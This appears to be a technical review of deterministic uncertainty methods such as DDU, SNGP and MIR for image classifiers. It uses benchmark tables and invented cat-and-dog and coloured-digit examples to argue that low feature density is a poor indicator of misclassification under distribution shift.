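DDU's networks trained on CIFAR-100 didn't show the obvious fault seen in those trained on CIFAR-10. They detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.809, level with MIR, although *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* reports 0.896 for DDU on this task. With CIFAR-10 as the foreign images, DDU's AUROC of 0.764 was the highest in the comparison. But DDU was still worse than every other method at ranking errors on CIFAR-100-C.

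| Method, trained on CIFAR-100 | OOD detection, SVHN (AUROC) | OOD detection, CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | Ranking errors on CIFAR-100-C (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.846 | 0.735 | 0.818 |
| Ensemble | 0.741 | 0.756 | 0.824 |
| SNGP | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.788 |
| MIR | 0.809 | 0.663 | 0.726 |
| DDU | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.635 |
| DCU | 0.978 | 0.755 | 0.750 |

The order of the methods differs greatly between the columns. The ensemble was the worst of the six at detecting SVHN and the best at ranking errors. DDU did better than SNGP on both OOD tests but much worse on the ranking test. The results are averages over five runs. Some of the OOD results vary a lot (by 0.112 for SNGP on SVHN), but the gap between DDU and the ensemble on the ranking test is large.

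In all these comparisons, the softmax entropy came from an ordinary network, while each density score came from a network trained differently. This weakens the comparisons because the two networks don't make exactly the same errors, and some errors are easier to detect than others. DDU and MIR both have a softmax layer, so a cleaner experiment would compare density and softmax entropy on the same network's predictions. Postels and colleagues don't report that comparison, which would show whether the density adds anything to the output the network already provides.

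### Larger images and more classes

For their ImageNet comparison, Mucsányi and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that had already been trained in the ordinary way and trained it for another 50 epochs with each method. They tuned each method's settings, then trained it with five random seeds. The ordinary network reached 78.5% accuracy, so this comparison doesn't share the problem of weak CIFAR classifiers.

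DDU also did badly at distinguishing corrupted images from clean ones. The test mixed equal numbers of clean images and images from ImageNet-C at the second of five severity levels, and measured how well each score separated the two groups. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675, even though the corruption was strong enough to reduce classification accuracy by 27%. On CIFAR-10-C, however, Mukhoti and colleagues had found DDU better at this task than softmax entropy and SNGP.

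The poor result may be partly due to ImageNet having only about 1,281 training images per class for 2,048 hidden features, which gives DDU's covariance matrices the same problem as on CIFAR-100. The benchmark also lists DDU among the methods that need a validation set to fit their uncertainty scores, whereas the original version uses the training images. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class. If the Gaussians were fitted to those images, they could describe very little of each class's shape.

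The Mahalanobis score, tuned on corruptions of that severity, performed best at this task, although it couldn't rank errors on clean images. It was also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label, whereas most other scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement.

They regard this as a strength, because a score that ignores ambiguity could complement one that measures it. The Mahalanobis score's rank correlation with the ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15, so the two scores contain different information. But a user who had only the Mahalanobis score would know that an image was unusual and have almost no indication of whether the prediction was right. The tuning makes this an extreme case, so other density scores may be more informative about errors.

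DDU's results look much better on familiar images. The benchmark's abstention test measures the classifier's average accuracy over all possible refusal rates. Refusing images in random order would give about the classifier's ordinary accuracy, which was 0.785 for the baseline. Every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91 and still ranked errors well on corrupted images.

These rankings would be strong evidence that density can rank errors well on ImageNet, even under shift, but only if the benchmark used density to score DDU in these tests. DDU also provides softmax entropy, which could produce such rankings on its own.

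The benchmark results are a clear reason not to generalise from small photographs. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their 13 tasks on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet-28-10. On nine of them, the rank correlation between the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less. A method that ranks errors badly on CIFAR-10-C could therefore do well on larger images, and vice versa. This makes the street-scene tests by Postels and colleagues more valuable, because they show MIR doing worse than softmax entropy outside the CIFAR datasets.

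### The 2026 benchmark

Hofman and colleagues tested DDU again in 2026, but they didn't repeat the test on shifted data. None of their image datasets contains corrupted versions of familiar images.

Their abstention test scores DDU by softmax entropy rather than feature density, because the test requires total uncertainty and the library has no combined score for DDU. On ImageNet, DDU reached an average accuracy of 0.928, compared with 0.927 for an ordinary network. This near-tie shows that DDU's training didn't damage its softmax output, but it doesn't measure how well density ranks errors.

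The OOD tests do use density, and the results depend on the dataset:

| OOD test (AUROC) | Ordinary network | DDU, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar foreign images | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10, very different foreign images | 0.912 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet, similar foreign images | 0.777 | 0.681 |
| ImageNet, very different foreign images | 0.779 | 0.798 |

Density did better than the ordinary network's score in three of the four tests. The exception used ImageNet and images that resemble its classes but don't belong to them, including a collection chosen because its classes are easily confused with familiar ones. DDU's AUROC of 0.681 in that test is close to the 0.675 that Mucsányi and colleagues found for mildly corrupted images, although the tests differ. On ImageNet, density seems to have the most difficulty with images that are only slightly unfamiliar. Blurred photographs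 and scenes shortly before dusk are more like those images than like photographs of textures.

In both ImageNet benchmarks, Hofman and colleagues started DDU from a normally trained network and trained it for only another 20 epochs. Spectral normalisation therefore had to change features the network had already learned, so the results may understate what DDU can do when training uses spectral normalisation from the start.

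The active-learning tests offer a more direct comparison, because DDU chose examples by density in one run and by softmax entropy in another. Average test accuracy as the number of labelled examples grew was higher with softmax entropy on all three datasets, though the margin on CIFAR-10 was tiny (0.819 compared with 0.814). On one tabular dataset, it was 0.693 with density, 0.839 with softmax entropy and 0.875 with random choice. This is only indirect evidence, because choosing informative examples isn't the same as ranking errors under shift, and the networks for tabular data had no residual connections.

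Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles to users who need one method for all these tasks, and call DDU "a sound alternative" when efficiency matters. Their results support using DDU on unshifted data if the user relies on softmax entropy for abstention and density for OOD detection, but not using density to decide which predictions on blurred or dark images to trust.

The library also covers language models, but its two methods for them don't estimate the density of hidden features. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those with the same meaning, while spectral entropy measures how similar the answers are. The published tests of semantic entropy measure its running time.

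The 2024 and 2026 benchmarks both use residual networks for images, as Postels and colleagues did, and neither tests density scores on newer image classifiers such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. The newer classifiers differ in architecture and training data, so their hidden features may respond differently to blur or darkness.

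## Why low feature density does not imply a wrong prediction

A density score can rank errors only if predictions become less reliable as the density falls. This is the third premise of the argument for density scores, and it can fail even when the first two hold. A shift may move an image's features away from the training data, and the density model may correctly give them a low likelihood, but the classifier can still label the image correctly.

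Density and error depend on different probabilities. If a classifier predicts class ŷ for an input with features z, its chance of being wrong is 1 − p(ŷ|z), where p(ŷ|z) is the share of inputs with those features that belong to class ŷ. The density estimates p(z), how common such features are in the training data. Neither determines the other, so a classifier could be right about every rare input and wrong about half of the common ones.

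### An example with two classes

A hypothetical network tells cats from dogs using two hidden features. The two classes are equally common, and each class's features follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, centred at (2, 0) for cats and (−2, 0) for dogs. The density model matches these two Gaussians exactly, so any failure comes from using density as the uncertainty score, not from a poor fit.

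The best rule is to answer "cat" whenever the first feature, z₁, is positive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this answer is wrong is

1 / (1 + exp(4|z₁|)).

The second feature doesn't appear in this formula, but it does affect the density.

| Features | Log-density | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the centre of the cats | −2.5 | 0.03% |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | −3.8 | 50% |
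| (5, 0), beyond the cats | −7.0 | almost 0 |
| (2, 4), to one side of the cats | −10.5 | 0.03% |

The density at (0, 0) is about 800 times the density at (2, 4), so a density score assigns much more confidence to the 50/50 prediction at (0, 0) than to the nearly certain one at (2, 4). At (5, 0), the density is low because the image is even less like a dog than most cat images are.

The figure of 0.03% at (2, 4) assumes that the rule for telling cats from dogs still holds there. Only about one cat in 3,000 has features that far from the centre, so the training data provide little evidence about that region. If the region contained mostly dogs, the low density would have been a useful warning. The example shows that density can rank inputs in the wrong order, but it does not show how often this happens.

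The same thing can happen to whole sets of images. Suppose that warmer light adds 4 to the second feature of every image, while fog moves the centre of both classes to (0, 0). Warmer light leaves the accuracy at 97.7% but lowers the average log-density from −3.5 to −11.5. Fog cuts the accuracy to 50% but lowers the average log-density only to −3.8. On a test set with equal numbers of warm and foggy images, low density would have an AUROC of about 0.2 for detecting misclassification, because most of the errors would be on foggy images and nearly all the warm images would have lower densities than the foggy ones.

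Density contains some information about errors on the unshifted images (AUROC about 0.77), because the boundary between the classes runs through a region with few images. But softmax entropy, which depends only on z₁, reaches an AUROC of 0.96.

### Features that do not affect the label

Real networks have many more directions like the second feature. DDU's main network for CIFAR-10 has 640 hidden features and ten classes. Its output layer computes ten logits as linear combinations of the features, and the class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, nine of which are independent. The features can therefore move in 631 independent directions without changing the class probabilities.

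DDU's Gaussians cover all 640 feature directions. Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its spread, so each adds 1 on average to a familiar image's squared distance, whether or not it affects the prediction. If the cat-and-dog network had 99 features like its second one, density's AUROC for ranking errors on unshifted images would drop from 0.77 to about 0.53. With 639, it would drop to about 0.51, while the AUROC of softmax entropy would stay at 0.96.

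This is close to the explanation that Postels and colleagues favour. They accept that an input's location in feature space helps indicate whether the prediction is correct, but they argue that features also contain other information, which makes them a poor basis for judging correctness. They cite the results for SNGP, which computes uncertainty from its prediction and ranked errors better than the density methods did. In the example, logits of 2z₁ and −2z₁ would reproduce the best rule. Both are zero at (0, 0), whereas one is 4 at (2, 4). SNGP's score, which is high when no class has much support, would therefore rank the two points correctly.

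DUQ also takes its uncertainty from the prediction, but Postels and colleagues found that it ranked errors on CIFAR-10-C slightly worse than softmax entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.773 compared with 0.782. The example suggests that this is because DUQ's score does not compare the classes with one another. It measures the distance to the nearest class centre and ignores how close the second-nearest is. That distance is 2 at (0, 0) and 4 at (2, 4), so DUQ wrongly gives (2, 4) the higher uncertainty, as density does.

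Even a direction that the output layer uses may be irrelevant to a particular error. A feature that separates trucks from ships has little bearing on whether the network has mistaken a cat for a dog.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that irrelevant features harm OOD detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they computed Mahalanobis scores from four networks trained on ImageNet, two residual networks and two vision transformers. Reducing the features to between 32 and 256 directions, chosen using both in-distribution and OOD images, raised the AUROC for detecting OOD images by more than ten percentage points on average. For the transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the best a linear classifier could do when trained on both kinds of image.

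A developer can't use this trick in practice, because the right directions depend on which foreign images the model will encounter. When Li and colleagues chose the 32 best directions for one foreign collection, detection got much worse on two others. Ranking errors is easier in this respect, because the output layer's weights already show which directions can affect the prediction.

To test why density is poorly calibrated under shift, a researcher could score one trained network's predictions on the same shifted images in three ways: by density over all the features, by density over only the directions that affect the class probabilities, and by softmax entropy. If irrelevant features are the main problem, the second score should do much better than the first. If the second score still does much worse than softmax entropy, the main problem is that density does not account for the boundary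 between the classes.

### Errors where the density is high

Density will also miss errors on familiar but ambiguous inputs. The clear and ambiguous digits in Dirty-MNIST had overlapping densities. Half of the training images were ambiguous, so ambiguous digits were not unusual. The overlap didn't come from a bad density model, because density separated pictures of clothing from the digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

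In the cat-and-dog example, density is somewhat lower near the boundary because few images lie there. But if the training data contain many ambiguous cases, they fill the gap between the classes, and density may be as high at the boundary as anywhere else.

Street scenes probably contain many such cases. Every training frame has pixels along the edges of objects, where even a good network can confuse the pavement with the road. Features of these edge pixels are common in training, so their density should be high even though errors are frequent. Softmax entropy is also high along those edges, as in the scene with the lowest sun. This could explain part of density's poor ranking on Cityscapes-C and CARLA-C, but nobody has published the per-pixel breakdown that would confirm it.

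Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate the difference with Two Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. Their network's softmax entropy was high only along the boundary between the crescents, while DDU's density was high on the crescents and low everywhere else. They call DDU's behaviour ideal, and it is for recognising points that belong to neither crescent. But an uncertainty score used to rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong should also be high where the crescents come close together, even if there are training points nearby.

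Ambiguity doesn't explain every failure under distribution shift. At dusk, the driving networks labelled the sky "building", although it was not ambiguous to a person. Blur and noise can also make a clear image ambiguous in a way that no training image was, and density could then detect it. The explanation fits errors on clean and mildly shifted inputs best. Researchers can check it on ImageNet, because several people have labelled its images. If ambiguity is the cause, density should rank errors much better after they remove the images on which people disagreed. In the ImageNet comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score was unrelated to that disagreement, as expected if ambiguity is the cause, but it also failed to rank errors in general.

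Softmax entropy also misses some errors in dense regions. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had learned nothing that distinguishes dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Similarly, if a shift moved a cat's features to (−2, 0) in the invented example, the network would classify it as a dog with high confidence, and both entropy and density would look normal. Such errors lower the AUROC of both scores, so they don't explain why density does worse than entropy.

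### Good densities and good class probabilities

Mukhoti and colleagues call the conflict between good densities and good class probabilities "objective mismatch". They state in Proposition 5.3 that a mixture model with one component per class might not be best at both. The only Gaussian mixture of this kind that can be best at both is the one that uses each class's own mean and covariance, as DDU's does.

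The proof uses the point where the sum of log q(y|z) and log q(z) is largest. The gradient of the sum is zero there, so the gradients of the two terms must cancel. Either both are zero, or any small change that improves the class probabilities lowers the density.

They fitted three models to the artificial data mentioned earlier, in which 4% of the labels are wrong. The table gives each model's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

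| What the fit maximised | Loss for the labels | Loss for the density |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the labels | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| Likelihood of both together, as in DDU | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Likelihood of the features | not applicable | 4.707 |

The middle row's density model is almost as good as the last row's, but its class probabilities are worse than the first row's. Mukhoti and colleagues found a similar problem on CIFAR-10, where class probabilities from DDU's Gaussians were almost as accurate as those from its softmax layer (95.88% compared with 95.97%) but had nearly twice the calibration error (4.12% compared with 2.23%).

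These results justify keeping a separate softmax layer. They don't explain why q(z) ranks errors badly, because even a perfect density would rank them badly. In the cat-and-dog example, the mixture that generated the data gives both the best possible density and the best possible class probabilities, so there is no mismatch between the two, yet it still assigns a higher density to (0, 0) than to (2, 4).

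The example also shows that one remark in the proof is too strong, namely that a Gaussian mixture can be best at both tasks only if the features of the classes are perfectly separated. The cat and dog features overlap, yet with unlimited data the true mixture would be best at both. The conflict arises when the data don't follow one Gaussian per class, as happens when wrong labels put some points from every cluster into the wrong class.

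An experiment could test whether density ranks errors poorly because the Gaussians fit badly or because density is the wrong score. DDU's Gaussians give both the density q(z) and, through Bayes' rule, the class probabilities q(y|z). If the entropy of q(y|z) ranked errors well but q(z) did not, the Gaussians would contain the necessary information, and the problem would be using density as the score. If both ranked errors poorly, the Gaussians' fit would be suspect.

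At least in OOD detection, a density model that fits the features better does not necessarily detect OOD inputs better. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured covariances with the identity matrix, which ignores the shape of the classes. As they did so, the model fit in-distribution images less and less well but steadily got better at detecting OOD images.

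In their one-dimensional example, a badly wrong density model would detect foreign points better than the true density does. Familiar points follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and foreign points follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar points detects the foreign ones with an AUROC of about 0.86. It loses accuracy because it is also low for familiar points around −2, where foreign points almost never occur. A wrong model centred far to the left would rank points from left to right, and its AUROC would be about 0.92.

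Li and colleagues argue that a detector needs the ratio p(x|foreign)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. The ratio also stays the same when the inputs are described in different coordinates, whereas the ranking of inputs by density can change. For example, passing a Gaussian feature through its own cumulative distribution function makes it uniform between 0 and 1. All familiar values then have the same density, even though the transformation loses no information. The ranking of predictions by density therefore depends partly on how the network happens to scale its features.

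### Uncertainty about the weights

In an appendix, Postels and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the fact that deterministic methods use a single set of weights. A full account of the hidden features would average over all the weights θ that fit the training data:

p(z) = ∫ [ ∫ p(z|x, θ) p(x) dx ] q(θ) dθ,

where p(x) is the distribution of inputs and q(θ) is the distribution of plausible weights. DDU and similar methods fit their density to the features from one network, so they compute only the inner integral. According to Postels and colleagues, this is enough for detecting foreign inputs, but it underestimates the uncertainty of the prediction and so gives a poor indication of the expected error. They present the argument as an intuition and don't test it.

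Fixed weights cannot explain why an ordinary network's softmax entropy ranked errors better than DDU's density on all four datasets, because both methods use fixed weights. Fixed weights may, however, help to explain why ensembles and MC dropout usually ranked errors better than single networks did.

SNGP, like DDU, computes its features with fixed weights, but it also estimates a covariance for the weights of its output layer. Its better ranking could come from that covariance or from using the logits in its score. A researcher could test this by setting the covariance to zero in a trained SNGP network and ranking the same predictions again. If the ranking hardly changed, the covariance would not be the reason for SNGP's advantage.

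Averaging densities over several networks wouldn't necessarily help, either. Suppose five networks all represented cats and dogs as in the invented example. Each would give (2, 4) a low density, so their average would be low too. An ensemble's usual epistemic score measures disagreement about the class, so it would show little uncertainty here, because all five networks would agree that the image shows a cat.

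The integral is also hard to apply to separately trained networks. A hidden feature might respond to ears in one network and to wheels in another, so the same point z means different things in different networks. A fair test would fit a density model to each network's features, convert its scores to ranks, and average the ranks for each image. If this closed most of the gap to softmax entropy, it would support the argument about fixed weights.

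Li and colleagues question more generally whether weight uncertainty can identify foreign inputs. With unlimited training data, the plausible weights would narrow to a single set of values and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but foreign inputs would still exist. They trained an output layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty of its weights. As they added training data, the layer became worse at detecting foreign images, and its performance approached that of a layer with fixed weights. This is less of a problem for ranking errors, because low uncertainty about a shifted image is appropriate if the added data have settled how to classify it.

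### The case for reading two signals

In DDU, the user checks the density first and turns to softmax entropy only if the density is high. The method was not designed to rank errors by density alone. In the cat-and-dog example, this procedure works reasonably well. At (0, 0), the density is high enough for the user to consult the softmax output, which gives each class a probability of one half, a sign that the prediction may be wrong. At (2, 4), the user sets the prediction aside because the density is low. The densities rank the two points in the wrong order, but this does no harm because the user never compares them.

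On this reading, Postels and colleagues tested only half of DDU on a task that needs both halves. That is a fair objection to treating their results as a measure of the complete system. But it doesn't make the third premise true, and DDU's first step still relies on that premise. If warmer light pushes every image below the density threshold while accuracy stays at 97.7%, DDU will reject thousands of correct answers. Softmax entropy can't prevent this, because the user checks it only for images above the threshold.

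A stronger defence is that a correct answer isn't always trustworthy. Far from the training data, the answer depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, so it may be right by luck. Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated this with five networks trained on one-dimensional data with a gap. Inside the gap the networks gave conflicting answers, some with great confidence. Whatever the true label there, some networks would be right and others wrong, and a user with only one of them couldn't tell which kind it was. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. The distribution of softmax entropies varied considerably between networks.

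Aleatoric uncertainty measures how much labels vary among similar inputs, so it is undefined for an input if nothing like it ever occurs in the data. Low softmax entropy for such an input is not evidence that the input is unambiguous.

Luck is a much less plausible explanation for correct predictions on blurred or brightened photographs of familiar objects. Li and colleagues point out that developers choose architectures and data augmentation so that predictions stay the same under changes that don't affect the label. A convolutional network can recognise a horse that has moved to a corner of the image largely because of how convolutions work. Li and colleagues argue that in many applications, a network should handle such images correctly rather than flag them as different.

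Mukhoti and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 between density and an ensemble's epistemic score. Such agreement would support using density as a sign of missing knowledge, but the correlation is based on just three pairs of averages, one for each training set size, and their published averages reproduce it exactly. Both scores indicate less uncertainty when a network has more training data. The correlation does not show whether they agree on which individual images are uncertain, which is what ranking errors requires.

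Retraining can help distinguish luck from reliable generalisation. A researcher could train 30 networks from different random weights and count how many classify each shifted image correctly. Low density would be a justified warning for images that only some of the networks classify correctly, but a false alarm for images that all of them do. However, networks with the same architecture can share a bias, and they may agree about a region without data only for that reason. Mukhoti and colleagues note that ensembles tend to do badly on Two Moons because the dataset is so simple that every network extrapolates in the same way.

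## What stronger regularisation does to calibration and accuracy

Density scores depend partly on features that are irrelevant to the label, and distance-aware regularisation makes a network keep more of those features. Stronger regularisation could therefore help a score detect unfamiliar inputs without helping it rank errors, and it could also affect the network's predictions. Two research groups tested the effect of varying the regularisation.

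### Regularisation strength and rotated digits

Postels and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST handwritten digits and tested them on digits rotated by 0 to 180 degrees. For each method, they repeated this at several regularisation settings and correlated the setting with rAULC, which measures how well a score orders predictions by correctness. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A Spearman correlation compares only their order, so it equals 1 whenever one quantity always rises with the other.

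| Method | Setting | Pearson correlation with rAULC | Spearman correlation with rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | weight of the gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | limit for spectral normalisation | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | limit for spectral normalisation | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | weight of the reconstruction loss | 0.76 | 0.96 |

A larger gradient penalty regularises DUQ more strongly, as does more weight on the reconstruction loss for MIR. DUQ tended to rank its errors worse as regularisation increased, while MIR ranked its errors better almost every time.

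The signs of the correlations for DDU and SNGP are harder to interpret, because a smaller limit means stronger regularisation, and Postels and colleagues don't make clear whether they correlated rAULC with the limit or with the strength of the regularisation. If they used the limit, stronger regularisation was associated with better rankings for DDU and worse ones for SNGP, and if they used the strength, the opposite was true.

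Their formula for spectral normalisation is probably a misprint. It divides each weight matrix by c times its largest singular value, which would leave a largest singular value of 1/c, so a larger c would mean stronger regularisation. But they also write that a larger setting regularises SNGP less, and elsewhere they describe the constraint as a largest singular value equal to c.

On either reading, DDU and SNGP moved in opposite directions, although both used spectral normalisation. Chance may explain part of this. The appendix lists eleven tested limits, from 1 to 15. If the correlations were computed from those eleven values, two unrelated quantities would show a Spearman correlation at least as strong as DDU's about one time in five, and at least as strong as SNGP's about one time in twenty.

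A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If DUQ's rAULC fell from 0.61 to 0.60 in even steps as the penalty grew, the correlation would be close to −1, but the drop would be too small for users to notice. This may be why Postels and colleagues conclude that only MIR and MC dropout are sensitive to regularisation strength, despite the strong correlation for DUQ.

### What these networks could preserve

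Postels and colleagues note that spectral normalisation requires residual layers, but they describe the MNIST networks only as having three hidden layers of 100 units each and mention no residual connections. Without such connections, spectral normalisation does nothing to prevent feature collapse.

The first layer also reduces an image's 784 pixel values to 100 numbers, so at least 684 independent changes to the pixels have no effect on the hidden features. A residual connection around the second or third layer couldn't restore the information lost in the first.

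So for DDU and SNGP, the experiment probably tested smoothness but not distance preservation. It can't show whether stronger distance awareness would help a residual network, the architecture both methods were designed for. The result for DUQ is more informative because its gradient penalty works with any architecture.

Rotation also produces some errors that no regularisation could expose. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6. Even a network that preserved distances perfectly would place it among the nines, where the density is high, and classify it as a 9 with high confidence.

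### Foreign images and rotated clothing

Postels and colleagues also checked whether stronger regularisation improved OOD detection, the task it was meant for. They tested the MNIST networks on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. They found no evidence that stronger regularisation helped methods based on Lipschitz constraints detect these OOD images, although MIR did improve. They suggest that L2 distance between pixels may not be a meaningful distance between images.

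They repeated the experiment with networks trained on FashionMNIST, using MNIST and Omniglot as the foreign images. Again, changing the regularisation strength affected MIR and MC dropout but not DUQ or SNGP. They published no FashionMNIST plot for DDU.

An earlier version of their paper compares the methods, each at one chosen setting. The first two columns of results below give rAULC on rotated images, and the last two give AUROC for OOD detection.

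| Method | Rotated MNIST | Rotated FashionMNIST | Trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST as foreign images | Trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST as foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.541 | 0.071 | 0.890 | 0.732 |
| MC dropout | 0.592 | 0.484 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| DUQ | 0.614 | 0.418 | 0.902 | 0.951 |
| SNGP | 0.589 | 0.347 | 0.932 | 0.892 |
| DDU | 0.383 | 0.335 | 0.839 | 0.908 |
| MIR | 0.724 | 0.474 | 0.970 | 0.990 |

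DUQ did well in all four tests. It probably did so without any distance-aware regularisation, since the best weight for its gradient penalty was zero here too. Its advantage over softmax entropy is therefore more likely to come from its output layer.

Rotated clothing is also an exception to the usual failure of density scores. Softmax entropy ranked those predictions barely better than chance, while the density scores DDU and MIR reached 0.335 and 0.474. A density score can therefore rank errors better than softmax entropy when softmax entropy ranks them poorly enough.

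The gap between DDU and MIR on rotated digits is surprising because both fit Gaussians to 100 hidden features. For these small networks, Postels and colleagues computed DDU's means and covariances directly from the training features, as the original method does, so the unusual fitting procedure they used on CIFAR-10 can't explain the gap. It more likely comes from how the methods regularise their features, though DDU was also used without the architecture it needs.

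MIR didn't outperform softmax entropy on every dataset. With a ResNet-18 on SVHN's house-number images with added noise, MIR had an rAULC of 0.719, compared with 0.842 for softmax entropy and 0.677 for DDU.

### Adding constraints to residual networks

A later study, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023), tested spectral normalisation in networks where it could work as intended. It compared three versions of the same architecture: one without residual connections, one with them, and one with both residual connections and spectral normalisation. It used each version in NatPN, which estimates densities with a normalising flow, and in DUE, which uses a Gaussian process.

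They measured OOD detection and, using accuracy and the Brier score, how well the network still predicted under distribution shift. Improving one of these can worsen the other. The shifted data were coloured MNIST digits, CIFAR images with the mildest of five levels of corruption, and tissue images from Camelyon, a medical dataset whose shifted part comes from different hospitals.

Combining residual connections with spectral normalisation reduced feature collapse and improved OOD detection on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. But it made predictions worse under shift and didn't significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that such constraints don't improve the trade-off between detecting unfamiliar data and predicting well on it.

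The residual connections provided most of the protection against collapse. In an artificial dataset with two clusters of points side by side, a classifier needs only the horizontal coordinate and can discard the vertical one. An unconstrained network did discard it, and then gave high likelihoods to points far above and below the clusters. Residual connections alone prevented this, and adding spectral normalisation with a loose limit made almost no further difference.

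The limits in the image tests were also loose. Charpentier and colleagues used validation results to choose limits of 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, far above 1, the value below which the bi-Lipschitz bound holds. Their results therefore describe the constraint as people use it in practice. A stricter limit might reduce collapse further, but it might also harm the predictions more.

Changing the whole architecture had clearer benefits. On CIFAR-100, replacing a ResNet-50 with EfficientNetV2, a more recent convolutional network with fewer parameters, improved NatPN's Brier score from 0.237 to 0.171 and raised its accuracy from 84.2% to 88.4%. Its epistemic score detected foreign images about equally well with both networks (AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.895).

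Using more hidden features generally led to similar or better predictions on both familiar and shifted data, especially for NatPN, but using too many could worsen OOD detection. Charpentier and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in training, whereas the constraints did harm for a different reason.

None of these measurements shows how well density ranks a network's errors. A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as the quality of the probabilities, so it can get worse just because the network makes more mistakes.

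### Why keeping colour can harm predictions

Charpentier and colleagues use the coloured digits to explain the damage under shift. They trained on ordinary MNIST and tested on digits with one of the three colour channels set to zero, so that a white stroke might turn yellow. Colour is irrelevant to which digit an image shows, so a network that discards it will treat a yellow 3 exactly like a white one. A network that has to keep colour will produce different features for the two.

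A small invented example shows how the extra feature can change a prediction. Suppose that a network computes a shape feature s, which is larger for clearer digits, and a colour feature c, which is 0 for white digits and −1 for yellow ones. Let its margin, meaning the correct class's score minus that of the strongest rival, be

margin = 4s + 5c.

The network labels a white digit with s = 1 correctly because its margin is 4, but mislabels a yellow copy because the margin falls to −1. If the network had discarded c, the margin would have stayed at 4.

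The weight of 5 on colour can remain after training because every training digit is white. The colour feature is therefore always 0, so the weight never affects the loss and minimising the loss doesn't correct it. Such uncorrected weights seem a likelier cause in this case than the spurious correlations that Charpentier and colleagues suggest these features introduce, because a colour that never varied in training could not have been correlated with the digits. Weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss, could in principle remove them, but it was set to only one millionth in this experiment.

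The effect on the density score depends on what the network does with colour:

| Treatment of colour | Prediction for a yellow digit | Density for a yellow digit |
|---|---|---|
| The features discard it | unchanged | unchanged |
| The features keep it, but the class scores ignore it | unchanged | lower |
| The features keep it, and the class scores depend on it | may become wrong | lower |

Low density is a false alarm if the class scores ignore colour. If they depend on it, low density does accompany errors, but only because the network kept a feature that helped cause them, so a user would get a better warning but a less accurate classifier.

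Even that warning wouldn't separate right from wrong predictions among the yellow digits. In the example, a clearer yellow digit with s = 1.5 has a margin of 1, so the network labels it correctly. Its colour feature has moved as far from the training data as the misread digit's, so colour lowers the density equally for both, even though the margin distinguishes them.

Discarding colour is not always safer. If a yellow digit meant something different from a white one, a network that discards colour would make mistakes that no score based on its features could detect. Whether a feature is worth keeping depends on which shifts will occur when the network is used, and we can't tell this from the training data.

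### Comparison with the ablations of DDU and SNGP

With the architecture unchanged, adding spectral normalisation to DDU and SNGP also made little difference to how well they detected out-of-distribution images. The main exception was DDU trained on CIFAR-100, which improved by five points at detecting Tiny-ImageNet.

That gain may be consistent with the finding by Charpentier and colleagues that the constraints did not significantly help on CIFAR-100, because their study used different foreign images (house numbers, faces, tissue samples, and photographs from the STL10 collection). They report that improvements were inconsistent across foreign datasets, and DDU's gain didn't extend to house numbers.

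Spectral normalisation also shows little sign of reducing accuracy on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues report 80.98% accuracy for DDU and 80.26% for an ordinary softmax network. DDU's softmax probabilities were also slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 4.10% compared with 4.62%. DDU's small changes to the network may have contributed to these differences.

Those figures show no harm from the constraint, but they measure accuracy only on ordinary test images. Charpentier and colleagues found harm when the data shifted. They also applied spectral normalisation to batch normalisation layers, which DDU leaves alone, so the harm to DDU may be smaller. To measure it, a researcher would have to compare the same DDU network with and without spectral normalisation on corrupted images, recording its accuracy and how well density and softmax entropy rank its errors.

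### Two findings about reconstruction

The two groups seem to disagree about whether a stronger reconstruction loss helps. Postels and colleagues found that it improved both the ranking of errors and OOD detection. Charpentier and colleagues found that it did not prevent feature collapse and did not help on CIFAR.

The results disagree partly because they come from different data. Postels and colleagues got their positive results on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Charpentier and colleagues also saw NatPN improve on MNIST, both in OOD detection and in its predictions on coloured digits, but they found no such benefit on more complex images.

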